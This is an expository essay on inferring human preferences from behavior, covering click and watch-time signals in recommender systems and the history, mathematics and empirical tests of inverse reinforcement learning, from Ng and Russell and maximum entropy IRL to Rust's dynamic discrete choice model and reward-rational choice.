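In 1994, Masahiro Morita and Yoichi Shinoda followed eight people through about 8,000 Usenet messages and found that they spent longer on the messages they later rated as more interesting. The Bellcore team saw that reading time might eventually replace ratings and save users the work of rating. GroupLens recorded how many seconds people spent on each article, but it did not use these times in its predictions.

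*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) describes how later studies of reading time disagreed. Claypool and colleagues confirmed that reading time and scrolling could predict interest in web pages. But Kelly and Belkin found that reading time did not indicate whether a document was useful to someone searching for information, because it varied too much between people and tasks. The difference makes sense, because people browsing the news stay with a story they enjoy, while people looking for a bus timetable leave as soon as they find it.

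Recommender systems moved to behavioral data anyway, as much for business reasons as for accuracy. The anthropologist Nick Seaver spent years interviewing and observing people who build music recommenders. In his account, developers came to see small improvements in predicted ratings as a poor guide to whether people enjoyed a service. They had detailed logs of what users did, which seemed more trustworthy than ratings, and their companies increasingly earned money from subscribers, who might leave. So their goal changed from predicting users' opinions to keeping users. Seaver compares the resulting systems to traps, which work only if their designers understand how the prey behaves.

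Netflix also moved away from star ratings. Xavier Amatriain, who had measured the noise in ratings, later worked there. In 2013 he and his colleague Carlos Gómez-Uribe told *Wired* that many ratings were aspirational. Customers said they often watched foreign films and documentaries, but they seldom did. The Bellcore test could not detect this error. In 2017 Netflix replaced its stars with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, after a trial in which the simpler buttons drew 200% more ratings.

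The engineers were probably right that past viewing predicts future viewing better than star ratings do, but it doesn't necessarily show what people value. A customer who rates documentaries highly but watches comedies might be flattering themselves in their ratings, or might want to watch more documentaries but be too tired in the evening.

### Where people look before they click

Search engines had the same problem earlier, since a click on a result could mean that the page was relevant or merely that it was at the top. Joachims and colleagues used eye tracking to separate the two. They gave students ten questions to answer with Google, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic, and recorded where they looked. They obtained eye movements for 29 students in the first phase and usable recordings for 16 in the second. They secretly altered the results for some of those 16, either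 swapping the top two or reversing the whole page.

Students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked on the first much more. Some of this could reflect a good ranking, but reversing the order of the results showed that people do respond to quality. After the reversal, the average rank of the clicked result moved down from 2.66 to 4.03, and the number of clicks per search fell from 0.80 to 0.64. Students favored highly placed results even when they had looked at better ones, which the researchers call trust bias. The researchers also found a quality bias, because whether someone clicked on a result depended on how good the other results were. We would expect this from any choice model, but it means that a click can't be an absolute judgment of one page.

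Joachims and his colleagues therefore turned clicks into comparisons. If someone clicks on the third result and skips the first two, they probably prefer the third to both. The click doesn't show whether they prefer it to the fourth, which they may never have seen. The eye movements support this rule. Before clicking on the third result, students had looked at the second 83% of the time and the first 74% of the time, but at the fourth only 48% of the time. Preferences inferred this way agreed with those of human judges about 80% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. A follow-up, *Evaluating the accuracy of implicit feedback from clicks and query reformulations*, found that when someone rewords a query, comparisons between results from the different searches are also reasonably accurate.

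Other researchers built the effect of position into a click model, which predicts clicks from both where people look and what they think of what they see. In the simplest version,

$$P(\text{click on } i \text{ at rank } k)=\theta_k\,\gamma_i,$$

where $\theta_k$ is the chance that a person examines rank $k$ and $\gamma_i$ is the chance that they click on result $i$ once they have examined it. Suppose people examine the first rank 90% of the time and the fifth rank 30% of the time. A page that gets clicks from 18% of searches at the top has $\gamma=0.2$, while a page that gets 9% at rank five has $\gamma=0.3$. The second page is more attractive, although it gets half as many clicks.

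This correction needs outside information. If a search engine always puts the same page first, the page's clicks determine only the product $\theta_1\gamma_i$, and no amount of such data can separate the two factors. Showing the page at different ranks can separate them, so engineers sometimes shuffle a few results. The simple model also leaves out trust bias, since it assumes that position affects only whether people look.

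### Confidence in place of ratings

In 2008 Yifan Hu, Yehuda Koren and Chris Volinsky adapted matrix factorization to behavioral data from about 300,000 television set-top boxes. They wrote $r_{ui}$ for the number of times household $u$ had watched program $i$, so that 0.7 meant 70% of one showing. They did not treat this number as a measure of liking. A program that someone watches every week may simply be on every week, so they argued that more viewing should raise our confidence that the household likes the program, not our estimate of how much. Their method minimizes

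$$\sum_{u,i}(1+\alpha r_{ui})(p_{ui}-w_u\cdot h_i)^2$$

plus a penalty for large numbers. The target $p_{ui}$ is 1 if the household watched the program at all and 0 if it didn't. Each program it never watched counts as weak evidence of dislike. With $\alpha=40$, the value they used, one full viewing gets 41 times the weight of a program the household never watched.

This method interpreted behavior more carefully than one that treated minutes watched as star ratings. The team also gave less weight to programs that came on while a household stayed on the same channel, because people often leave the television running. But separating confidence from liking and choosing a weight of 40 were both modeling decisions, which the team justified by how well the method predicted what people would watch the following week. The method also still used squared error, although a target of 0 or 1 can't have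 normally distributed noise.

### The logit rule under another name

The next step removed the numerical target altogether. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2009), in *BPR*, which stands for Bayesian personalized ranking, assumed that a person prefers any item they have bought, viewed or clicked on to any item they haven't. If $x_{ui}$ is the score the model gives to item $i$ for person $u$, the loss is

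$$L=-\sum_{(u,i,j)}\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x_{ui}-x_{uj})}}+\lambda\lVert\Theta\rVert^2 .$$

The sum runs over every combination of a person $u$, an item $i$ they have interacted with and an item $j$ they haven't. The final term discourages large values of the model's parameters $\Theta$. The fraction inside the logarithm is the logit rule for a pair, with separate item values for each person.

Rendle and his colleagues cited neither Bradley and Terry nor Luce, and they didn't derive the formula from a theory of choice. They wanted the system to rank all items for each person, with no ties and no cycles, and presented the logistic curve as a way to guarantee this. They also noted the formula's similarity to a common way of scoring rankings, the proportion of pairs that a system puts in the right order. Each pair counts as 1 if its order is right and 0 if it is wrong. This jump makes the score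 hard to optimize directly, so earlier researchers had often replaced it with a smooth curve chosen by rule of thumb. Rendle and his colleagues took pride in deriving their curve from maximum likelihood instead.

Neither reason is specific to the logit rule. Giving each item a single score and comparing the scores produces a ranking without cycles, so the probit curve would work equally well. Maximum likelihood leads to the logarithm of the logistic curve only because they had already assumed that the logistic curve gives the probability of preferring one item to another. Their argument for choosing this logarithm over squared error is better. Squared error suits normally distributed numbers, whereas predicting which item someone will choose is a classification problem.

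The more doubtful assumption is that the customer compared both products in each pair. A judge in a Bradley-Terry experiment tastes both kinds of pork, but a customer who bought one shampoo may never have seen the other 3,999 products in the shop. Suppose 80% of customers see shampoo A and 10% of those buy it, while 10% see shampoo B and 40% of those buy it. Overall, 8% of customers buy A and 4% buy B. If these purchases are independent, 7.7% of customers buy A but not B and 3.7% buy B but not A. A model that uses the same product scores for all of these customers will estimate the odds that they prefer A at about 2 to 1, even though customers who see B buy it four times as often as customers who see A buy A.

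The method also treats all these pairs as independent evidence, so one careless purchase counts as thousands of separate observations favoring the same product. One of the paper's data sets records 426,612 purchases by 10,000 people in a shop with 4,000 items, which produces up to 1.7 billion comparisons.

The paper tested the loss on this shop and on a set of Netflix data with the star values removed. The researchers hid one action per person and checked whether the model ranked the hidden item above items the person had not interacted with. On the Netflix data, a model trained with the loss did about as well with 8 numbers per person as the kind of model Hu and his colleagues used did with 128. This was good evidence that the loss helped predict behavior, but the hidden actions depended on what people had seen, just as the training data did, so the test could not show whether the scores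 reflected people's tastes. Such comparisons became standard, and *Debiased Explainable Pairwise Ranking from Implicit Feedback* (2021) attributes the growing popularity of pairwise ranking to its strong performance in them.

Some researchers have instead collected the information missing from these pairs. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) records what people expect of films they haven't seen. According to the paper, existing approaches to recommendation don't explicitly model the user's choice or explain how a recommendation helps with it. In an earlier field experiment on MovieLens, Guy Aridor and others found that recommending a film made people more likely to watch it, even after accounting for the effect of making them aware of it. Recommendations changed what people expected of the film, so a choice to watch can reflect the recommendation as well as the viewer's own opinion.

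### Watch time

In 2016 Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin described YouTube's two-stage recommender. The first stage selected a few hundred candidates from millions of videos. It used the logit rule in the form of a softmax over the videos, trained to predict which one a person would watch next. The team had thumbs-up ratings and surveys but trained on completed views because there were far more of them, including for obscure videos that hardly anyone rated.

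The second stage ranked the candidates by expected watch time. The engineers explained that ranking by clicks often promoted misleading videos that people clicked on and then abandoned. They fitted a logistic regression, which is the logit rule for a yes-or-no outcome, to whether people clicked on each video they were shown. They then weighted each click by the number of minutes watched and gave every video that was not clicked a weight of one. If people see a video $N$ times and click on it $k$ times, watching for $T_1,\dots,T_k$ minutes, the odds the model learns are

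$$\frac{\sum_i T_i}{N-k}=\frac{E[T]}{1-P}\approx E[T],$$

where $E[T]$ is the average watch time each time the video appears and $P=k/N$ is the share of appearances that lead to a click, which is usually small. Suppose one video gets clicks from 10% of the people who see it and they leave after a minute, while another gets clicks from 4% who stay for five minutes. The first wins on clicks, but the second earns twice as much watch time.

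Here the exponential of the model's score estimates minutes watched, rather than an option's weight in a choice. The engineers had changed what the formula predicts to suit their goal, and they ran live experiments to test whether people watched more. They could measure watch time accurately, but it is a good measure of value only if people want to spend more time on YouTube whenever they do so.

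### Engagement and considered preference

In a paper that first appeared in 2022, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modeled each user as two decision-makers, one impulsive and one that considers what the user wants in the longer run. The impulsive one can keep the user scrolling after the other would have stopped. In a simplified version, a viewer wants to watch five videos and then stop. After the fifth video and each later one, the viewer continues on impulse with probability $p$, which adds $p/(1-p)$ videos on average. If $p$ is 0.5, the viewer watches an average of six videos. If the platform finds more tempting videos and $p$ rises to 0.9, the viewer watches an average of 14 and regrets nine of them.

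A platform with better videos might also raise the total to 14, because the viewer wants to see more. Viewing totals alone don't show which case is which. Kleinberg and his colleagues concluded that whether more engagement is good for users depends on the kind of content and on how users decide, and that a platform has to learn both from something other than engagement. They proved in a theoretical model that engagement can diverge from what users want, but didn't estimate how often it does.

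Smitha Milli and colleagues measured the gap on Twitter in an audit run in February 2023 and published in 2025. They collected the tweets that Twitter's ranking selected for 806 users and the most recent tweets from the accounts those users followed, and asked the users about both. Among political tweets, 62% of those the ranking selected expressed anger, compared with 52% of the recent ones, and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 38%. Users slightly preferred the ranking's selection to the most recent tweets overall, but not among political tweets.

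Milli's team also tried ranking the same tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility but tended to favor tweets from the user's own political side. Part of that reduction could come from users' reluctance to hear from opponents, so stated preferences aren't necessarily the considered preferences of Kleinberg's model either. Survey respondents also give up nothing by asking for serious content, much as they pay nothing for the mug in a hypothetical purchase.

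In a 2023 experiment, Poruz Khambatta and others built recommenders that aimed at either people's actual preferences or what they ideally wanted, and assigned 6,488 participants to use them. Recommendations based on ideals got somewhat fewer clicks, but people who received them felt better off, were willing to pay more for the service and said they were more likely to use it again. Most of these outcomes are survey answers, and the participants used an experimental service for a short time.

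In a working paper updated in 2025, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on people's Facebook, Twitter and YouTube feeds for six weeks. People who saw fewer of these posts spent less time on the platforms. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxic posts arouse curiosity without necessarily making people better off. Under a model that uses watch time to measure value, hiding the posts would have counted as a loss to users.

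The case for behavioral signals is still strong. Most people rarely rate anything, so a system that relied on ratings would serve an unusual minority. Behavior takes time or money, which discourages people from claiming tastes they don't have. Behavioral data also arrives quickly enough to catch changes in what people want, and it covers obscure items. The results from search and Twitter suggest that clicks often correctly indicate which of two things people would rather see. They fail mostly where temptation, outrage or position on the page also affects what people do. Engineers can correct for some of these influences, as click models do for position.

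Correcting for a system that changes its users is harder. In 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues published a seven-week field experiment conducted in 2023 on X (formerly Twitter). They randomly assigned active users in the United States to a chronological feed or the platform's algorithmic feed. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more engaged, and some of their political opinions moved to the right. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect. A likely reason is that the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. A recommender later trained on these users' clicks would treat tastes that the earlier algorithm had helped create as if they predated that algorithm.

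## Inverse reinforcement learning, from perfect to noisy rationality

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer what people value from sequences of choices. Recommender engineers can often treat a click as a choice on its own, but a driver's turn onto a side road makes sense only as part of a sequence, because the driver usually cares less about that road than about where it leads.

Its usual setting is a Markov decision process. This has a set of states, such as places on a map, and a set of actions, such as the turns available at each junction. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$ and earns a reward $r(s,a)$. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The value of taking an action now and acting as well as possible afterward is

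$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a).$$

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for the policy that earns the most reward, where a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reward function behind someone's behavior.

### A demonstrator who never errs

Control engineers posed the problem first. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) worked back from an optimal policy to the criterion it optimizes, in some simple cases. In *When is a linear control system optimal?*, Kalman (1964) asked the same question about linear systems with quadratic costs. He found that a stable control law minimizes some cost of this type only if its feedback meets a certain condition at every frequency. Some control laws don't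 meet it, so the assumption that a control law is optimal for some cost of this type can be false.

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought the question into machine learning under the name inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms. They wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give artificial agents a reward when nobody can write one down. They assumed that the observed behavior was optimal, meaning that in every state the observed action has a $Q$-value at least as high as any other action's.

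A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition. Every $Q$ is then zero, so all actions tie and any behavior is optimal. Ruling out zero doesn't help much, because a reward that is positive for the demonstrator's actions and zero for all others also works, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Ng and Russell picked one answer by preferring reward functions that make the alternatives look clearly worse than the observed behavior, but nothing in the data favors that answer.

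A second problem with assuming perfect rationality is that people's choices vary. Suppose a driver takes the highway home on nine days out of ten and the back streets on the tenth. If both choices are optimal, the two routes must be worth the same, so the model doesn't account for the driver taking the highway far more often.

### Separate arguments for one formula

In 2007, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir treated the reward function as an unknown to be estimated by Bayesian statistics. For this they needed the probability of the observed actions under each possible reward function, and they used

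$$P(a\mid s)\propto e^{\alpha Q(s,a)} .$$

This is the logit rule with $Q$ in place of an option's value. $\alpha$ expresses confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well. When $\alpha$ is zero, the demonstrator acts at random, and when it is large, the demonstrator almost always chooses the best action. The exponential form was chosen mainly for convenience, because it makes better actions more likely and is easy to work with.

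Modeling choices as noisy removes the problem of the zero reward, at least in simple cases. If both routes are worth zero, the driver should choose each with equal probability. A reward function that favors the highway by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2 with $\alpha=1$, makes the driver's ten trips about 40 times as probable as the zero reward does. Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's preference for rewards that make the observed behavior clearly better than the alternatives amounts to a prior belief that most rewards are zero.

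Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived an exponential formula in a different way. They described each route $\zeta$ by a list of features $f_\zeta$, such as miles of highway and number of left turns, and assumed that its reward is a weighted sum, $\theta\cdot f_\zeta$. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had shown in 2004 that a learner whose routes have the same average features as the demonstrator's earns the same reward, whatever the weights. But many mixtures of routes have the same averages.

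To choose among them, Ziebart's team borrowed a principle that the physicist E. T. Jaynes had proposed in 1957. When several probability distributions fit what is known, one should use the distribution with the highest entropy, because it adds the fewest assumptions. The problem is then to maximize $-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\ln P(\zeta)$ while keeping the average features at their observed values. With a multiplier $\theta$ for the features and $\eta$ to make the probabilities add up to one, setting the derivative to zero gives

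$$-\ln P(\zeta)-1+\theta\cdot f_\zeta+\eta=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\zeta)\propto e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}.$$

The multipliers that enforce the match turn out to be the reward weights.

For example, suppose three equally long routes involve zero, one and two left turns, and a driver averages half a left turn per trip. The driver could produce that average by splitting trips evenly between the first two routes, or by taking the first route 75% of the time and the third 25%. The principle instead gives probabilities of 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%, where each additional left turn multiplies a route's probability by 0.43.

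This argument is about what an observer should conclude from averages, and it doesn't establish how drivers actually choose. This driver might take the third route a quarter of the time to stop at a bakery, and never take the second. The average would still be half a turn, but the model would be wrong about the second route by 27 percentage points. Adding a feature for the bakery would help, so the formula's accuracy depends on whether the analyst has thought of the right features.

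The 2008 method also gives skewed predictions when actions have uncertain results. Suppose a person can choose between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that pays $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The method gives the gamble a weight of $(e+e^{-1})/2\approx1.54$ and the safe action a weight of 1, so it predicts that people will gamble 61% of the time, although both actions are worth the same on average. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to an entropy that includes the randomness of the world. In 2010 Ziebart, Andrew Bagnell and Anind Dey replaced it with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the person's own actions.

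In 2009 the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum used the formula to study how people work out someone's goal by watching them move. They showed participants animations of a figure moving through a simple maze and asked how likely it was to be heading for each of several marked places. Their model assumed that an observer expects the figure to follow the logit rule and uses Bayes' rule to infer its goal from its movements. The best version of the model closely matched participants' judgments.

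The experimenters designed the figure's movements, so nobody in the experiment chose a path. The results support the idea that people expect others to be noisily rational, but they don't show that people act that way, since everyone could share the same mistaken theory of how others behave. The evidence is therefore more useful to engineers who want a robot to guess goals as a human observer would than to those who want it to learn what the person being watched actually values.

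### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Economists had worked with nearly the same model since the 1980s. In 1987 John Rust studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the city buses of Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher decided whether to replace each bus's engine. A new engine was expensive, but an old one cost more to run and was more likely to break down. In Rust's model, the state was the bus's mileage since its last engine replacement.

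Zurcher did not always replace engines at the same mileage, as a perfect optimizer who cared only about mileage would have done. Rust assumed that Zurcher also knew things the analyst did not, such as a mechanic's opinion of a particular engine. Rust represented this knowledge by adding a private term $\varepsilon(a)$ to the reward for each action, with a new value drawn each month from a Gumbel distribution with mean zero. In the model, Zurcher chooses the action with the highest $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$. This is McFadden's random utility model with planning added.

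Next month's private terms are still unknown when Zurcher plans, so he has to average over them. With Gumbel noise, the average value of the best action is

$$V(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},$$

in units where the noise has a scale of one. Putting this in place of the maximum in the definition of $Q$ gives what machine learning researchers call the soft Bellman equation,

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\ln\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s',a')} ,$$

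and Zurcher's choices follow the logit rule with these values of $Q$.

In the maximum entropy account, a person has no private terms but maximizes expected value plus the entropy of their choice probabilities, which again produces the logit rule. Substituting the logit probabilities into that sum gives a maximum of $\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, as in Rust's model. Both accounts therefore lead to the same soft Bellman equation, which has only one solution because of the discount factor, so they yield the same $Q$ and the same behavior.

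*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) describes how Rust's estimation method and maximum causal entropy IRL arose independently, and proves them equivalent when the reward is a weighted sum of features. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) calls the two models nearly isomorphic. Computer scientists had thus developed, two decades later, a model closely related to one that economists already knew made restrictive assumptions about noise.

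Ramachandran and Amir's rule differs slightly because its $Q$ assumes perfect choices from the next step onward. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three equally good paths lead from A to B. One branches off at A, while the other two stay together until a later junction. Under Ramachandran and Amir's rule, the two options at A have the same $Q$, so half the drivers take the first path and a quarter take each of the others. The soft Bellman equation adds $\ln2$ to the value of reaching a junction with two equally good ways forward. Twice as many drivers therefore go toward the junction as take the first path, and each path gets a third of the drivers.

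### The same noise, different advice

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) notes that no record of states and actions could distinguish the Gumbel model from the entropy model. Which one is right doesn't matter for predicting behavior, but it matters a great deal for deciding how to help someone.

Suppose a driver chooses once between two routes with values 1 and 0. The logit rule gives the driver a 73% chance of taking the first route. If taking the second is a mistake, as Ramachandran and Amir assumed, the driver gets an average value of 0.73, and a navigation app that always imposed the first route would raise it to 1. In Rust's model, the driver takes the second route for good private reasons, such as an errand. Counting those reasons, the driver's own choices have an average value of $\ln(e+1)$, or 1.31, and the same app would lower it to 1.

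The gap of 0.58 between 1.31 and 0.73 is the entropy of the driver's choices. Rawat and Rust explain that in econometric models this entropy measures the average reward from things people know and the analyst doesn't. In the maximum entropy account, it is a bonus for acting unpredictably. They see no clear reason why anyone would want such a bonus, but they mention a more plausible reading from Matějka and McKay, in which entropy measures the effort of finding out which option is better.

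IRL researchers have not settled on one interpretation of the noise in human choices. Gleave and Toyer describe the entropy bonus as a way to treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues allow that the person may know something the learner doesn't, or that the behavior may be intrinsically random.

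### A reward function that fits anything

Under the noisy model, a reward of zero can't explain why someone favors one option, but setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its observed probability, $r(s,a)=\ln P(a\mid s)$, can still explain any behavior. The exponentials of these rewards add up to one in every state, so the log of their sum is $\ln 1=0$ and every future state has a value of zero. $Q$ then equals $r$, and the logit rule returns exactly the observed probabilities.

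If our driver takes the highway 90% of the time, the reward is $-0.11$ for the highway and $-2.30$ for the back streets. The method works equally well for someone who navigates by tossing coins, or by any other habit that gives every action a nonzero probability. If the reward function is unrestricted, no such behavior in a single environment can contradict the logit rule.

The logarithm is one member of a large family. Given any reward function that fits, and any number $h(s)$ for each state, the reward function

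$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)h(s')-h(s)$$

produces the same behavior. It pays $h$ for arriving in a state and takes it back on leaving. Over a whole trip these payments cancel except for the $-h$ of the starting point, which is the same for every route. Cao and colleagues proved that, for a given environment, this family contains every reward function that explains a given noisy policy. In a world with 1,000 states, 1,000 numbers remain free even after unlimited observation.

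Two rewards that predict the same behavior can make different predictions when the environment changes. Someone who walks home through a park may enjoy the park or may only want to reach the shop at its far gate. A reward for the path and a reward for the destination can predict the same walks until the city moves the gate. Rawat and Rust describe a simulation by Justin Fu and others in which a four-legged robot learned from demonstrations and then lost the use of two legs. A learned reward that mixed goals with the mechanics of walking failed completely, while one that separated them let the robot develop a new way of crawling. Fu's guarantee that the two can be separated requires that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that rewards depend only on the state.

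Economists usually choose one reward function from the family by fixing the reward for one action in every state. Lee, Sudhir and Wang, for instance, studied readers of serialized fiction and assumed that giving up on a story has a reward of zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the model will still fit past behavior perfectly but may make wrong predictions for a new environment. Cao and colleagues show that behavior can identify the reward function up to a constant without such an assumption, if people who share that function are observed in two sufficiently different environments or with different discount rates.

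Some questions can be answered without the true reward function. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) show that the log-probability reward correctly measures how much better one policy is than another in the original environment, because the extra reward terms cancel. The result assumes that people follow the logit rule and that the analyst knows their discount factor.

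### Taxis in Pittsburgh and routes on Google Maps

In the main early test on human behavior, Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They divided the data into about 13,000 trips and dropped the roughly 30% that were too short, too circular or too noisy. They fitted the models to a fifth of the remaining trips and tested them on the other 7,403, giving each model the start and destination of each trip.

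The road network had more than 300,000 segments, but the reward depended on only 22 features, such as miles of each type of road and numbers of left and right turns. A model with so few weights can't assign a separate reward to every turn, so the rewards couldn't simply be set to the log-probabilities of the observed choices, and the model's predictions could be wrong.

| Method | Average share of route distance matched | Trips matched over at least 90% of their distance |
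|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Ramachandran and Amir's rule, best version | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum margin method looks for weights that make the demonstrated routes score clearly better than all others. Rawat and Rust report the last result as nearly 80% of paths predicted correctly, but that figure is the average share of a route's distance that the model predicted correctly. The model came close to predicting the whole route on only about half of the trips.

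Choosing the fastest route matched 72% of the distance the drivers travelled. Learning their preferences added about six percentage points, only one of which came from using maximum entropy instead of the other logit model. The maximum entropy model also gave the drivers' actual routes nearly three times as much probability as the other logit model did, which is stronger evidence that it described their variation better. But the test compared it with only one other account of noise, and the researchers had limited the fitting to a set of reasonably good routes. The model also learned a single reward function for all 25 drivers, so part of what it treated as noise may have been differences in their preferences.

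A later version included the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion. Ziebart and colleagues report that it matched 82.6% of the distance and nearly matched the whole route on 61.0% of trips. As in Amsterdam's transit system, describing the options better helped more than changing the assumptions about noise. Models that predicted each turn from past turns, without a reward, matched only about 62% of the distance. Drivers seem to plan, and a model that assumes they do predicts their routes much better.

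That advantage was smaller for predicting daily activities. Ziebart and colleagues also used a national time-use survey to model how 12,248 Americans spent a day. They measured accuracy by the number of bits needed to record a day's activities, with fewer bits meaning better predictions. Their method needed 118.3 bits, compared with 122.6 for a model that used only how often one activity follows another. Their method also used each person's age and sex and the time of day, so the theory of choice may explain little of even this small improvement.

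By 2024, Matt Barnes and others had applied IRL to Google Maps, using 110 million trips and a reward function with 360 million parameters. Rawat and Rust call it the largest published application of IRL in a real-world setting and report that it improved route quality, measured by agreement with the routes people had taken, by 16–24%. The team used a noisy model of choice for the first part of a route and a perfectly rational planner, which needed less computation, for the rest. They adjusted the boundary between the two to balance accuracy against computing time. They were treating the amount of noise as a design setting, which made sense because they aimed to recommend routes people would take. Agreement with past trips is good evidence for that purpose, but weaker evidence about why people chose those routes.

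### Nine ways around the right-hand side

Ziebart and colleagues criticized the older rule because, given three equally good paths from A to B, it predicted that drivers would take one path half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. The criticism was fair, because the same rule could predict different shares for the trip back from B to A. But if two of the paths share most of their road, equal thirds look like the prediction for red and blue buses. Debreu's objection would favor shares closer to a half for the separate path and a quarter for each of the overlapping ones.

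The problem is worse for a robot watching someone's arm, because a person can vary any movement in countless small ways. Suppose people reaching past a laptop can take one path on its left or nine slightly different paths on its right. If all ten are equally good, the logit rule predicts that people will go right 90% of the time. If they actually go left half the time, a robot that relies on the rule will infer that going left is worth $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, more than going right, even if people don't care which side they use.

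Andreea Bobu and colleagues addressed this problem in *LESS is More* (2020). They traced the logit rule to econometrics, where it describes choices among separate options, and argued that it needed rethinking for continuous movements. Their alternative divides each movement's weight by a measure of how many similar movements are available, so that nine near copies together count about as much as one. It explained people's choices better than the logit rule in a user study, and it led to more accurate inferences in simulations where the researchers knew the true reward. They then used it with a robot arm that learned from people's demonstrations.

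As with the nested logit, someone has to decide which options count as similar. A similarity measure that is too broad will group together movements that people regard as different.

### When people depart from the rule

Similarity between options affects how the logit rule divides choices among the good ones. Other studies have found people favoring options that the rule treats as worse. More noise cannot explain this, because the most valuable option is always the most likely choice under the rule.

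Minae Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, give the example of choosing between a certain $100 and an 80% chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, so if reward means expected money, the logit rule predicts that most people will take it, but most people tend to take the $100. In user studies involving driving and stacking cups with a robot, prospect theory predicted such choices better. Prospect theory is a model from behavioral economics in which people misweigh probabilities and react differently to gains and losses. But a choice model is difficult to test when the reward is unknown. One could also keep the logit rule and assume that each extra dollar is worth less, which would explain why people take the $100 without a new theory of choice.

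In professional tennis the reward is known, because a server wants to win the game. Rawat and Rust cite a study in which Anderson and others concluded that professionals serve suboptimally because they misjudge how the direction of a serve affects their chances. In 2018 Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine similarly modeled people's errors as sensible actions based on wrong beliefs about how the controls they were using work. Their study of 12 participants suggested that this explained what people were trying to do better than random error did. An IRL system that assumes correct beliefs would infer that a beginner who keeps overshooting a landing pad prefers the ground beyond it.

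People also act differently when they know someone is learning from them. Mark Ho and colleagues (2016) found in *Showing versus Doing* that people asked to teach a task changed their behavior to make the goal clearer. A standard IRL algorithm learned more from their demonstrations than from those of people just doing the task. This departure from noisy rationality happened to help because exaggerated movements suggest a strong preference, and the teachers exaggerated in the right direction.

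### One rule for every kind of feedback

Demonstrations are only one way to tell a machine what to do. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan showed that researchers could read almost any human signal as a choice under the logit rule. Their framework needs two things for each kind of feedback. One is a set of options that the person could have chosen from, and the other is a translation $\psi$ from each option into robot behavior. The probability of choosing option $c$ is then

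$$P(c)=\frac{\exp\!\big(\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c'}\exp\!\big(\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\big)},$$

where $r(\xi)$ is the total reward for behavior $\xi$.

| Feedback | Options the person is assumed to have | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two behaviors | The two behaviors | The one chosen |
| Demonstrating a task | Every way of doing the task | The way demonstrated |
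| Pushing a robot's arm | Every possible push, including none | The planned movement, bent by the push |
| Switching a robot off | Switching it off or leaving it on | Stopping now or carrying on |
| Praising or scolding | Praise or scolding | What the robot did, or what the person expected instead |

For comparisons, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. The framework also covers people who never meant to give feedback. A robot that enters a room and finds a fragile vase intact in the middle of the floor can infer that the people who live there have been choosing to walk around it.

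A common formula lets engineers combine evidence from different sources, and the table makes each source's assumptions easier to see. Most of these assumptions are about which options the person had. If a robot vacuum runs over a cable and its owner doesn't stop it, the formula treats this as some evidence that the owner doesn't mind. But the owner may have been in another room and had no choice to make. The framework can handle this if someone specifies whether the owner was watching.

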